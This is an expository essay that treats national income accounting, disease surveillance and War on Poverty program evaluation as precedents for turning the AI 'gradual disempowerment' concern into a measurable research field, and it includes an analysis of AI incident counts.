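# Precedents for turning diffuse societal goals into technical research fields

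## What makes a social goal into a technical field, and why the question arises for AI

A technical field is a body of research in which researchers share measures, use repeatable methods and build on one another's findings. Most technical fields began with a fairly definite object of study, but some grew out of public concerns that at first had no agreed meaning. People wanted to stop epidemics, end poverty, treat job applicants fairly and protect the atmosphere long before anyone had settled what to count, which causes to study or which policies to compare. Epidemiologists, economists, computer scientists and chemists later turned parts of these concerns into quantities, models and designs, with very uneven success.

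Since 2025, some AI researchers have also wanted to build a technical field around a newer concern, that economies, states and cultures may stop responding to people once AI systems do most of the work in them. The older cases are the best available evidence on whether such a loosely defined concern can become a science and what the attempt would require.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

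AI developers usually use "alignment" in the narrow sense of intent alignment, which is making an AI system do what its operator or user wants. Society-level alignment is keeping the economy, the state and culture responsive to human interests when AI does much of the work in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that achieving intent alignment would not be enough to secure society-level alignment.

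The argument starts from the claim that today's societal systems are "fairly aligned", meaning only that they broadly produce what people want, with many exceptions. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. On this account, though, the systems stay aligned mostly because they cannot run without people. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output, so the American economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas gain by supplying it, and because the buyer has wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police, who could refuse an order. Harmful ideologies have needed people to hold them, and those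 that ruined their followers' communities tended to disappear along with them.

If AI systems replace human labour and thought in these roles, the dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over societal systems as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. This can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Suppose a company uses AI to cut purchasing costs, a ministry uses it to write the laws that the minister requested, and a media firm uses it to find the stories that hold attention. The prices, laws and stories together may still move away from what people would choose, and nobody has given any of these systems the task of preventing that.

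The systems check one another, since states regulate markets and voters discipline states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such checks can shift the burden from one system to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income, it fixes the economic problem, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on its payments and have less leverage over it. They cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and can be less responsive to citizens because they need little from taxpayers.

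How plausible this is depends mainly on whether AI will replace nearly all kinds of human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others, which is one reason labour's share of income held steady. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in forecasting that AI will compete in nearly all cognitive work, including whatever people would move to. The rentier states are suggestive, but they still rely on human police and officials, so their dependence on people is only reduced. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the importance of this dependence is hard to see because it has never been absent, and their thesis is hard to test for the same reason.

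They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and they call for fundamental research into "ecosystem alignment", the study of how to maintain human values and agency in complex systems of people and machines. They also propose metrics, such as AI's share of national output, but concede that many of these systems have no external reference points against which to measure alignment. A thermometer maker can check the instrument against melting ice, but nobody has a state of known responsiveness to compare others with.

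### Terms for measurement and intervention

Street safety is a more familiar problem that can introduce the vocabulary. Safety is the *construct*, the thing a city wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The number of road deaths in police records is an *indicator*, an observable quantity that stands for the construct, and the indicator's *validity* is the degree to which it tracks the construct. If deaths fell only because frightened parents kept their children indoors, the indicator would improve while the streets stayed just as dangerous. A raw count also tends to rise with traffic, so analysts divide it by an *exposure denominator*, the amount of activity in which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or people at risk.

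Suppose the city now lowers a speed limit. The limit is a *lever* if changing it predictably moves the measured outcome. Testing this requires the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the policy or technology under study, which nobody can observe on the same street in the same year. Comparing the street with its neighbours helps, unless drivers avoid the slow street and crowd onto the others. That would be a *spillover*, an effect of a treatment on people who did not receive it. The field also needs a *client*, a body with the authority, money and motive to use its results, here perhaps the city's transport department.

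The British economist Charles Goodhart's law originally stated that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the wider use of the name, for cases in which people optimise a system on a metric so hard that further optimisation is useless or harmful.

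### National income accounting

The United States entered the Great Depression without official accounts of its economy. The economist Willford King had estimated national income back to 1909, but his series was private work. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, a history of the measure, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes policymakers as having no reliable figures at all and guessing at how far activity had shrunk. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette had the Senate direct the Commerce Department to report on national income since 1929. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette believed that more federal spending would help end the slump and wanted to know how to allocate it. The department borrowed Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute in New York,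 to plan and supervise the work, and sent the Senate its report, *National Income, 1929-32*, in January 1934.

Kuznets had to turn "how bad is the Depression?" into something that clerks could add up. He defined *national income produced* as the market value of all the goods and personal services that the country turns out in a year, minus the value of the raw materials and equipment used up in making them. Without the subtraction, steel would count once as steel and again as part of a car. He defined *national income paid out* as what individuals receive for their efforts and property: wages, salaries, interest, dividends and the sums that owners withdraw from their businesses. The two totals differ by what businesses keep. A manufacturer with a net product of $1,000,000 might pay out $900,000 and retain $100,000, and in a bad year it might pay out more than it produced. So

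income produced = income paid out + business savings,

where savings can be negative. For the most part Kuznets and the department's staff worked upwards from the payments, industry by industry, using censuses, tax returns, payroll indexes and questionnaires. The final figures, which Kuznets (1934) published in *National Income, 1929-1932* that June, were these:

| Millions of dollars | 1929 | 1932 | Change |
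|---|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | 81,136 | 48,894 | −40% |
| Business savings | 1,896 | −9,529 | |
| Income produced | 83,032 | 39,365 | −53% |

Income had dropped by 14.4% in the slump of 1920–21, the only earlier fall in King's series. Prices also fell during the Depression, and Kuznets warned that no good index existed for correcting the totals, but he estimated that real income produced had fallen by between 30 and 40%. A senator could now use his figures to say how bad the Depression was and for whom. In the basic industries where Kuznets could separate wages from salaries, wages fell by 60% and salaries by 41%, while income from property across the whole economy fell by only 30%.

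Kuznets left a lot of production out of his total. He omitted the work of housewives and other family members because it belonged to family life rather than business and because he had no reliable way to price it, though he thought its volume across 30 million families "must be imposing indeed". He also omitted the use that people get from houses and cars they own, and estimated the missing rent on nonfarm homes alone at about $2.7 billion in 1930. He left out most earnings from odd jobs because he lacked data. These omissions made the total too small, and they also made it less accurate in a depression, when families do more for themselves and people out of work pick up odd jobs. Kuznets expected the omission of odd jobs to exaggerate the fall, and the omission of housework to make the total a poorer guide to production in those years.

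Other exclusions rested on value judgements. Kuznets did not count burglary or bootlegging as services, arguing that an investigator who does not want to impose his own values must take the law as the expression of social opinion. Prohibition ended in December 1933, a month before the report reached the Senate, so in much of the country the same sale of whisky would have been excluded from national income one year and included the next. Later, in *Concept of National Income*, Kuznets, Epstein and Jenks (1941) called national income "an appraisal notion", a description that fits most constructs people care about.

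In a section of the Senate report on the "uses and abuses" of the figures, Kuznets denied that a 30% fall in national income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income is twice as well off. Market prices depend on who has money, so servants' work for the rich counts for more in an unequal country than the same work would in an equal one. Income measures also leave out how hard or unpleasant the work was. He concluded that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". In the vocabulary above, he claimed that the indicator had fair validity as a measure of market production but little as a measure of welfare.

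### Five questions to ask of a field

A good set of accounts did not by itself tell anyone how to end a depression. That took other things, and they can serve as tests for any attempt to make a social goal technical:

1. Is there an agreed quantity?
2. Is there a causal model of what moves it?
3. Is there a lever?
4. Do repeated trials provide feedback?
5. Is there a client?

National income accounting has had a quantity to measure since 1934, and the measure has been updated repeatedly. *A Guide to the NIPA’s*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's handbook to the national income and product accounts, counts eleven comprehensive revisions up to 1999. In practice, having shared measures and repeatable methods means that even economists who dislike the measure can recompute it.

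The causal model came from John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). An obituary, *Simon Kuznets 1901–1985*, says Keynes's ideas could be quantified because the book and Kuznets's early income reports appeared at nearly the same time. The central idea was the multiplier. Money that a government spends becomes someone's income, and that person spends part of it in turn, so total income rises by more than the original outlay. Keynes used Kuznets's statistics to estimate the American multiplier at around 2.5. In an example from Policy Research in Macroeconomics, output has fallen by £100 billion, so with a multiplier of 2.5 the government would need to spend £40 billion to restore it. The calculation is only as accurate as the multiplier. During the Second World War, the accounts also guided more direct intervention. According to Fogel's memoir *Simon S. Kuznets*, Kuznets used them to set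 production targets for both the military and the civilian economy.

The client was always clear, since a senator who wanted to spend public money asked for the first figures and a government at war needed the later ones. The field is weaker on feedback about whether policies work. Statisticians get new figures every year and learn from each revision how to measure better, but a country goes through each recession only once. To judge whether a stimulus worked, economists need a counterfactual, which they have to take from a model, often the one under dispute.

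Society-level alignment starts from a worse position on most of these questions. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it lacks reference points, which leaves it without an agreed quantity to measure. They also think the loss of human influence could be irreversible, which would leave little room for repeated trials. The natural client is the state, but they expect the state's motive to serve people to weaken, like that of other systems.

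### Measurement without the goal

A field can pass most of these tests and still not give its founders what they wanted. Kuznets wanted to measure welfare. *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences*, an extract from a Columbia University Press book on his work, says he thought national income should in principle include the satisfaction people take in their own economic activity. He settled for income received and consumed because nobody could measure that satisfaction. He also hoped for estimates that would subtract "dis-service", starting with spending on armaments. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why he lost that argument. With war approaching, the president needed a measure of the country's total capacity to produce, and did not want one that made the nation look poorer with each new tank. On Coyle's account, the government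 chose the indicator that met its needs, and it had no urgent need to measure welfare.

The accounts still flourished, and governments came to treat growth in output as the main sign of economic success, which Kuznets had warned against in his first report. His warning is especially relevant to AI. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, growth is rapid and people may be comfortable, but a rising share of activity goes to building and running computing infrastructure for purposes that have little to do with those people. Accounts that value output at market prices would record all of this activity as growth.

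## Disease surveillance since the 1950s

Epidemics, unlike recessions, come back in much the same form. Public health officials deal with influenza every winter and measles in one town after another, so they have had many chances to learn which measures work. Their main tool is surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of health reports in order to act on them. Researchers have already tried its methods on reports of AI accidents and misuse.

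### From death registers to Langmuir

William Farr began compiling the causes of death in England and Wales in the late 1830s, soon after the state started to register deaths. He sorted the deaths by cause and place so that officials could compare a district with its neighbours and with its own past. In American public health, however, "surveillance" long meant the close observation of individuals suspected of having smallpox, plague or cholera. Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist of the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), applied the word to diseases in whole populations. Langmuir (1963), in *The surveillance of communicable diseases of national importance*, defined it as "continued watchfulness over the distribution and trends of incidence" through systematic reports. He also wanted the results sent regularly to everyone who needed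 them.

Epidemiologists had already learned from malaria that case reports needed checking. The CDC began monitoring malaria in 1946, partly because soldiers were returning from countries where it was common. When epidemiologists critically reviewed the crude reports using a specific case definition, they found that malaria had stopped spreading within the United States.

On 26 April 1955, about two weeks into the national polio vaccination campaign, health officials learned of six polio cases among children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. The Public Health Service asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the firm did so at once. Two days later the Service set up a polio surveillance unit at the CDC, which collected the states' reports of every case. Little polio occurs naturally in spring, so the excess cases stood out. Most of the vaccine-related cases were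 in California and Idaho.

The investigators could also count how many children had received the vaccine. TIME's *Medicine Cutter Verdict*, a report from later that year, put the number at about 401,000, of whom 79 developed polio, or roughly 20 per 100,000. Eleven of Cutter's 17 lots had no more cases than expected, and six had abnormally many. In *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, Neal Nathanson, who worked on the investigation, recalled only two faulty lots. The total number of cases also varies by source. TIME gave 169, including 90 among the children's contacts. The surveillance unit later accepted 204, with 11 deaths, and the CDC museum's record of Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, gives over 250. All the accounts point to the same manufacturer, so these differences did not affect the main decision.

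### How a surveillance system works

Influenza surveillance routinely follows the same steps, starting with a *case definition*. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, which describes the methods in use in 2023, defines influenza-like illness as a fever of at least 100°F and a cough or sore throat. This definition also includes people with COVID-19 and other infections, but any clinic can apply it without a laboratory. Each week, more than 3,000 health care providers *report* how many patients fit the definition and their total number of visits, the *denominator*. A clinic with 30 such patients among 1,000 visits has the same rate, 3%, as a clinic with 15 among 500.

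To judge whether 3% is unusual, the CDC calculates an *expected baseline*, the average percentage in weeks when little influenza is circulating. It then adds two standard deviations (a measure of how much the weekly figures normally vary) to get an *alarm threshold*. For the 2022–23 season, the national threshold was 2.5%, but regional thresholds ranged from 1.8% to 3.9%, so 3% would have been high in Massachusetts but ordinary in Texas.

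When a figure exceeds the threshold, the next step is *investigation*. About 400 laboratories test samples to determine whether influenza is responsible and which strains are spreading. The last step is *action*, such as updating the vaccine. Officials can then compare later reports with earlier ones to see whether the action helped. On the five questions, infectious disease control has an agreed quantity, a causal model (germ theory), levers such as vaccines and recalls, feedback from many outbreaks, and health departments as clients.

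### Serfling's model of excess deaths

Deaths need a more elaborate baseline because they rise every winter, even without an epidemic. After the 1918 pandemic, the US Census Bureau compared death rates in 31 large cities with those of the same months a year earlier and called the difference "excess mortality". The result depends on which year is used for comparison. According to CDC's history of its reporting system, Selwyn Collins refined the method in the 1930s, and fear of the Asian flu in 1957 led the agency to adapt his procedure for early detection.

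The CDC's Robert Serfling then published the version that epidemiologists still use, in modified forms. Serfling (1963), in *Methods for current statistical analysis of excess pneumonia-influenza deaths*, combined a long-term trend with a seasonal wave. In weekly form the model is

expected deaths in week *t* = *a* + *bt* + *c* cos(2π*t*/52) + *d* sin(2π*t*/52).

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* the weekly trend, and the two seasonal terms add up to a wave that repeats every 52 weeks and peaks on whatever date best fits the data. Analysts estimate the four numbers from periods without epidemics, so that earlier epidemics do not inflate the baseline. They then set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the curve.

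Suppose a group of cities has *a* = 400, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 60 and *d* = 0, with week 0 in mid-January. If weekly deaths normally scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 20, the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 20, or about 33 deaths, above the expected number.

| | Trend | Season | Expected deaths | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January (week 104) | 452 | +60 | 512 | 545 |
| Mid-July (week 130) | 465 | −60 | 405 | 438 |

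If 600 people die in that January week, the model calculates 88 excess deaths and triggers an alarm. A weekly total of 450 deaths would be unusually low in January but high enough to trigger the alarm in July.

About 5% of ordinary weeks, or two or three a year, exceed this threshold by chance. Serfling's procedure therefore required two consecutive weeks above it before an epidemic was declared. If ordinary weeks varied independently, the chance of any given two in a row exceeding it would be only about 1 in 400.

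Because the model needs only death counts and population figures, researchers can apply it to records going back decades. But it attributes any departure from the seasonal curve to influenza. *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*, a study of American deaths from 1959 to 2016, notes that the estimates depend on which months count as summer and that the model sometimes gives a negative number of influenza deaths.

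Changes in record-keeping can cause larger errors. Angamarca-Iguago, Cagua-Ordónez and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data*, applied Serfling's method to 11.2 million hospital discharges in Ecuador and found 50 epidemic weeks between 2014 and 2023. Under the standard diagnostic codes, respiratory cases among infants fell by 98%, from 10,606 in 2014 to 197 in 2015, while total infant discharges stayed about the same. Hospitals had almost stopped recording newborns' breathing problems as respiratory disease and were recording them as conditions of the period around birth. An analyst using only the standard codes would have mistaken this change for a real decline in illness.

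### Smallpox containment

The smallpox campaign changed how health workers used reports. The World Health Organization's intensified programme, which began in 1967, at first relied on public education and mass vaccination to make so many people immune that the virus would run out of hosts. But smallpox returned to some areas that had seemed free of it. Even where average coverage is high, vaccinators can keep missing certain villages or groups, and the virus can continue to spread among them.

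In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a smallpox team under the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everyone, so it looked for outbreaks and vaccinated around them. In this approach, which became known as ring vaccination, health workers found and isolated patients, traced their close contacts, and vaccinated those contacts and others nearby. The campaign then needed fast, complete reports of cases more than it needed to vaccinate districts without smallpox.

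Smallpox was unusually suited to containment by finding cases and vaccinating their contacts. Nearly every patient had a visible rash, no animals carried the virus, and the vaccine could still protect people in the first few days after exposure. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. COVID-19 was much harder to contain this way because people could spread it before they had symptoms, or without ever having any.

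### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google introduced a cheaper and faster indicator of flu activity. Doctors' reports took a week or two to reach the public, but people search for symptoms as soon as they feel ill. Google's engineers examined about 50 million search terms, picked those that had most closely tracked the CDC's past figures, and used them to estimate the current share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness.

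Google's flu estimates looked accurate at first, but they missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu and were later far too high. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They were more than 50% above the CDC's figures in the 2011–12 season and, at one point the following winter, more than double. Simply projecting the CDC's two-week-old figures forward did about as well or better. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

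With so many candidate search terms, some were bound to match past influenza seasons merely because they were popular in winter. People also searched more when the news covered influenza, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that affected what people typed. Search volume therefore indicated illness to some extent, but how well it did so changed over time. Lazer and his colleagues could measure the error only because doctors had kept sending their reports to the CDC.

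Much of the world still lacks comparable reports. Angamarca-Iguago and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most low- and middle-income countries do not have the laboratories to test hospital patients systematically for respiratory viruses. The few monitoring networks in equatorial Latin America cover a small part of the hospital population, mostly in cities. The United States has much denser reporting, but in January 2025 it gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, which coordinates influenza surveillance between countries.

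### Why AI incident counts do not measure risk

Several organisations now collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which volunteers contribute, mostly from news stories, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. It is tempting to treat a rise in such reports as a rise in danger, but the number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = true rate of harm × exposure × probability that a harm is reported.

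Suppose an AI system causes 20 harms per million uses, people use it 10 million times a year, and one harm in ten reaches a database. The database then receives 20 reports. The next year it receives 40, which could have happened in any of these ways:

| | Harms per million uses | Uses (millions) | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| System more dangerous | 40 | 10 | 10% | 40 |
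| System used more | 20 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| Journalists more interested | 20 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| System safer but used far more | 10 | 40 | 10% | 40 |

In the last row, reports have doubled while the risk per use has halved. A reader who sees only the final column cannot tell these cases apart. Health agencies have the same problem but can often estimate the missing quantities. The CDC, for example, adjusts its influenza hospitalisation rates for how often doctors test and how often the tests miss an infection. For most AI systems, the public does not know how many times the system is used or what share of harms is reported.

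### The 2026 test on autonomous vehicles

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, estimated a broad phase for each type of incident instead of an exact risk, as governments did when COVID-19 data were poor. The first of the six phases is *no evidenced occurrence*, which may only mean that nobody has looked, and the second is *rare occurrence*. A type of incident enters *rapid expansion* if incidents then grow faster than use of the technology. It becomes *endemic and unmitigated* if the rate settles at a high level, *endemic and mitigated* if controls reduce the rate and severity, and finally *rare and mitigated*. The phases are meant to guide policy, with passive monitoring for rare incidents and urgent investigation for expanding ones.

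Before assigning phases, they make up to three corrections. The first adjusts for reporting delay. If only 60% of a month's incidents normally reach the database by now, six recorded incidents suggest about ten real ones. The second divides incidents by exposure, such as miles driven. The third uses Google search volume to remove the effect of media attention. Here searches serve as a measure of public interest, which was one of the things that misled Google Flu Trends when it treated searches as a sign of illness. A set of rules then assigns each month to a phase based on its level of risk and recent trend.

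Autonomous vehicles offered a rare chance to check the results, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts from 2019 onwards with those from California's collision reports. (They give the overlap as 85 months, but their stated dates span only 74.) The two counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

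They then assigned phases separately from each source, and the phases agreed in 15.3% of months. To judge such a figure one has to know how much agreement would occur by accident. Two examiners who each pass 90% of essays at random will agree on 82% of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Given how often each source yielded each phase, the two would agree 9.7% of the time by chance. They agreed 15.3% of the time, so κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The public database was almost no help in identifying the phase that the mandatory reports implied.

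Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the first phase, while California recorded at least one collision every month. The phases could therefore have matched in at most 46% of months. In the months when the database contained incidents, the phases matched only about a third of the time. The database also includes accidents outside California and accidents involving Teslas under human supervision, and it over-represents dramatic events, while the state's reports include minor collisions. If newsworthy accidents and ordinary collisions follow different patterns, kappa should be low.

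News reports can badly mislead, as they did with the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the California records fell to nearly zero, but incidents in the database rose in the following months because journalists were writing about Cruise.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database had 39 incidents for 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile gradually fell, which is consistent with the cars becoming safer and driving more. But the decline was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars improved.

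### Falling back on experts

Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should determine phases, with statistics from the database as one input, since the statistics cannot determine them alone. An expert can read the reports behind the counts, discard irrelevant ones and add knowledge of where companies operate. In their own reading, they left out Tesla and picked three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They say two of these matched important shifts in the statistical analysis.

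This is weak support for expert panels. The researchers apparently did the reading themselves, and they already had the California data. A proper test would give the database to several independent experts who had not seen the state's records, then measure how well they agreed with the records and with one another. The researchers also concede that their turning points mark changes in exposure, meaning the number of cars on the road, and not in how dangerous each car was.

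Their second case, deepfakes, has no mandatory reports to check against. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They had no count of how many deepfakes people make, so they substituted the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After these corrections, the estimated risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. The jump appeared at the same date under many different statistical settings, so it is robust to those choices, but this does not show whether GitHub popularity tracks the use of deepfakes. The phase also depended on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the phase was "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers changed it to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the overall risk.

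No company or agency can recall deepfake programs, which anonymous users have copied thousands of times. By contrast, Cutter could recall its vaccine in 1955, and Uber stopped its tests within days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Regulators also knew which other companies to call. Abraham and colleagues found a significant fall in estimated risk after TikTok changed its policy in 2020, but no clear benefit from later national and international frameworks. They suggest that rules work when they apply to a platform that many people depend on.

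Governments could supply some of the missing denominators. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect figures on how much people use AI systems, by sector and purpose, and link these figures to incident reports. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to report some serious incidents. Usage figures would be harder to get for models that anyone can download and run privately, and the same difficulty arises with deepfakes.

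For gradual disempowerment, the difficulty starts earlier, with defining a case. A collision has a date, a place and usually a vehicle owner, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen in full without any single event that a doctor or journalist would report. Researchers who analyse chatbot conversations for signs of disempowerment can count conversations, but they still have to decide what qualifies as a case. Ozone monitoring networks have never needed a case definition, because their instruments measure the amount of a gas directly.

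## Program evaluation since the War on Poverty

When President Lyndon Johnson declared war on poverty in January 1964, the US government had no official definition of poverty, which it needed to count poor families. Over the next decade, Congress and federal agencies also wanted to know what the new spending had achieved. Their demand for answers helped turn program evaluation, the study of whether public programs work, into a technical field.

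### Counting the poor

President Johnson's economic advisers first set the poverty line at $3,000 a year for every family. Mollie Orshansky, a researcher at the Social Security Administration, objected that a family with many children cannot live as well as a couple on the same income. *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher, 1992) describes how she replaced the $3,000 line.

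Orshansky started from food, the one necessity for which the government had worked out minimum standards. The Department of Agriculture published four food plans, of which the "economy" plan was the cheapest. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she calculated

poverty threshold = cost of the food plan × 3.

For a couple with two children who did not live on a farm, the economy food plan came to about $1,055 a year, or 72 cents per person per day, which gave a poverty threshold of $3,165. The next plan up gave $3,995 for the same family, which was 26% higher. According to The American Prospect (1994), she worked out thresholds for 124 types of family. She published her results in January 1965, and the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran Johnson's War on Poverty, adopted the lower set that year. That set became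 the government's official definition of poverty in 1969.

The poverty threshold gave the campaign an agreed measure of poverty, which the government still uses. Officials compare the threshold with a family's cash income before tax, so food stamps and tax credits have no direct effect on the official poverty rate, even though they later became two of the largest forms of help for poor Americans. Since 2011 the Census Bureau has published a supplementary measure that includes them.

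As spending on the poor grew, demand for proof that it helped grew too. In 1965 Johnson ordered federal agencies to compare the costs and results of their programmes. Four years later, the Westinghouse Learning Corporation reported that Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, did little lasting good. Its researchers had compared children who attended with children from the same areas who did not. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher replied in 1970 that the children who did not attend had probably been better off from the start, so the comparison could make even a useful programme look harmful.

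### The social indicators movement

Other social scientists wanted regular statistics on the condition of society to complement the national income accounts. Their movement took its name from *Social Indicators*, a book Raymond Bauer published in 1966 after a project for NASA on how the space programme might affect society. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare then set up a panel of experts that, according to Resources for the Future, worked on seven areas, including poverty, health, crime and social mobility. In January 1969, in the last days of Johnson's presidency, the department published *Toward a Social Report*, a trial run for an annual account of the nation's social condition.

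Senator Walter Mondale had proposed in 1967 that a Council of Social Advisers should write such reports, modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers, which had served presidents since 1946. Its three members, presumably social scientists, would have gathered data, analysed trends and assessed government programmes (Solovey, 2024). Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an adviser to President Nixon, supported the idea. Time's *Social Policy* summarises his view that citizens often start to think a problem matters only when someone can measure it. The Senate passed Mondale's bill in September 1970, but the House did not act on it, as Mondale noted in *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency*. A second attempt failed in 1972, and Congress never created the council.

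Critics of the bill argued that the economic council could do the work if it hired some sociologists. The proposed council would also have had less to offer a president. Economic advisers could use Keynes's multiplier to recommend the size of a tax cut when unemployment rose, but social advisers had no accepted theory of why crime rose or trust fell, and so no policy to recommend. Some researchers tried to supply such theories with large computer simulations of society. The social indicators movement left useful data, including the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' attitudes and circumstances since 1972. The government published its third and last volume of social indicators in 1980.

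### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Evaluators had more success when they asked the narrower question of what a particular programme does to its participants. They state this question in a notation that Jerzy Neyman devised for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. For each person *i*, *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) is the outcome with the programme and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) is the outcome without it, so the programme's effect on them is *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) − *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0). Imbens and Xu (2024) explain in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that one of the two outcomes is always an unobserved counterfactual.

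Suppose, though, that we could see both for four people who might join a training programme:

| Yearly earnings | Without training | With training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Ben | $4,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Carla | $6,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Dan | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

The average effect of the training is $1,000. If only Ann and Ben enrol, because they earn least and need help most, trained people earn $4,500 on average and untrained people earn $7,000. The training then appears to lower earnings by $2,500 a year. Campbell and Erlebacher suspected this kind of error in the Head Start study.

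Now suppose a lottery picks two of the four for training. The six possible pairs produce differences of −$2,500, −$500, $1,000, $1,000, $2,500 and $4,500 between the trained and the untrained. These average exactly $1,000, so random assignment gives the right answer on average, but any single lottery can be far off. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the estimate across all possible lotteries, here about $2,200. Larger groups reduce it. With 400 people in the same proportions, half of them trained, it would be about $190. In large trials, the true effect lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time.

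### The negative income tax experiments

In 1968 the Office of Economic Opportunity began using random assignment to test a general plan for ending poverty. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and James Tobin favoured a *negative income tax*, under which the state guarantees each family a basic sum and reduces the payment as the family earns more:

payment = guarantee − tax rate × earnings.

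With a guarantee of $3,800 and a tax rate of 50%, a family that earns $4,000 receives $1,800, and payments stop when earnings reach $7,600. Economists expected people on such a plan to work less, because they would need wages less and would keep only half of each extra dollar they earned, but did not know how large the drop would be.

The New Jersey experiment ran from 1968 to 1972 and guaranteed incomes for three years. Its treatment group shrank from 1,216 people to 983 by the end, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024). Experiments followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; Seattle and Denver (the largest); and Manitoba, Canada. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) calls them the first large randomised field experiments in economics.

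The experiments greatly reduced disagreement about how much a guaranteed income discourages work. Reviewing the American results, the economist Alicia Munnell reported that they implied a smaller effect than most non-experimental studies had, and that the estimates fell within a much narrower range. Later reviewers generally concluded that people had worked only slightly less. Riddell and Riddell dispute this. They found that earlier analysts had used only about half of the New Jersey households and had relied on faulty data from Manitoba. With fuller records, they estimate that women in those two experiments were 17–26% less likely to work and worked 32–36% fewer hours. Men's work fell by 6–10% in Manitoba, in Denver and at the Pennsylvania site of the New Jersey experiment. Manitoba families offered the income also reported being happier and more satisfied with their marriages, benefits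 that researchers in the 1970s had paid little attention to.

The most influential finding concerned divorce, which the designers of the Seattle and Denver experiment had not planned to study. They had assigned some families to a negative income tax, some to a training programme, some to both and some to neither. The first results, in 1977, showed almost twice as many breakups among families in the experimental group over two years. Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980), in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, reported increases among black and white couples but not among Chicano couples, and their final report in 1983 put the increase at 40 to 60%. The finding had already done political damage in 1978, when the Carter administration was proposing cash help for two-parent families, partly because it thought existing welfare, which mostly went to single mothers,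 drove fathers away. At the Senate hearings Moynihan, by then a senator, told the administration that the experiment cast doubt on this argument.

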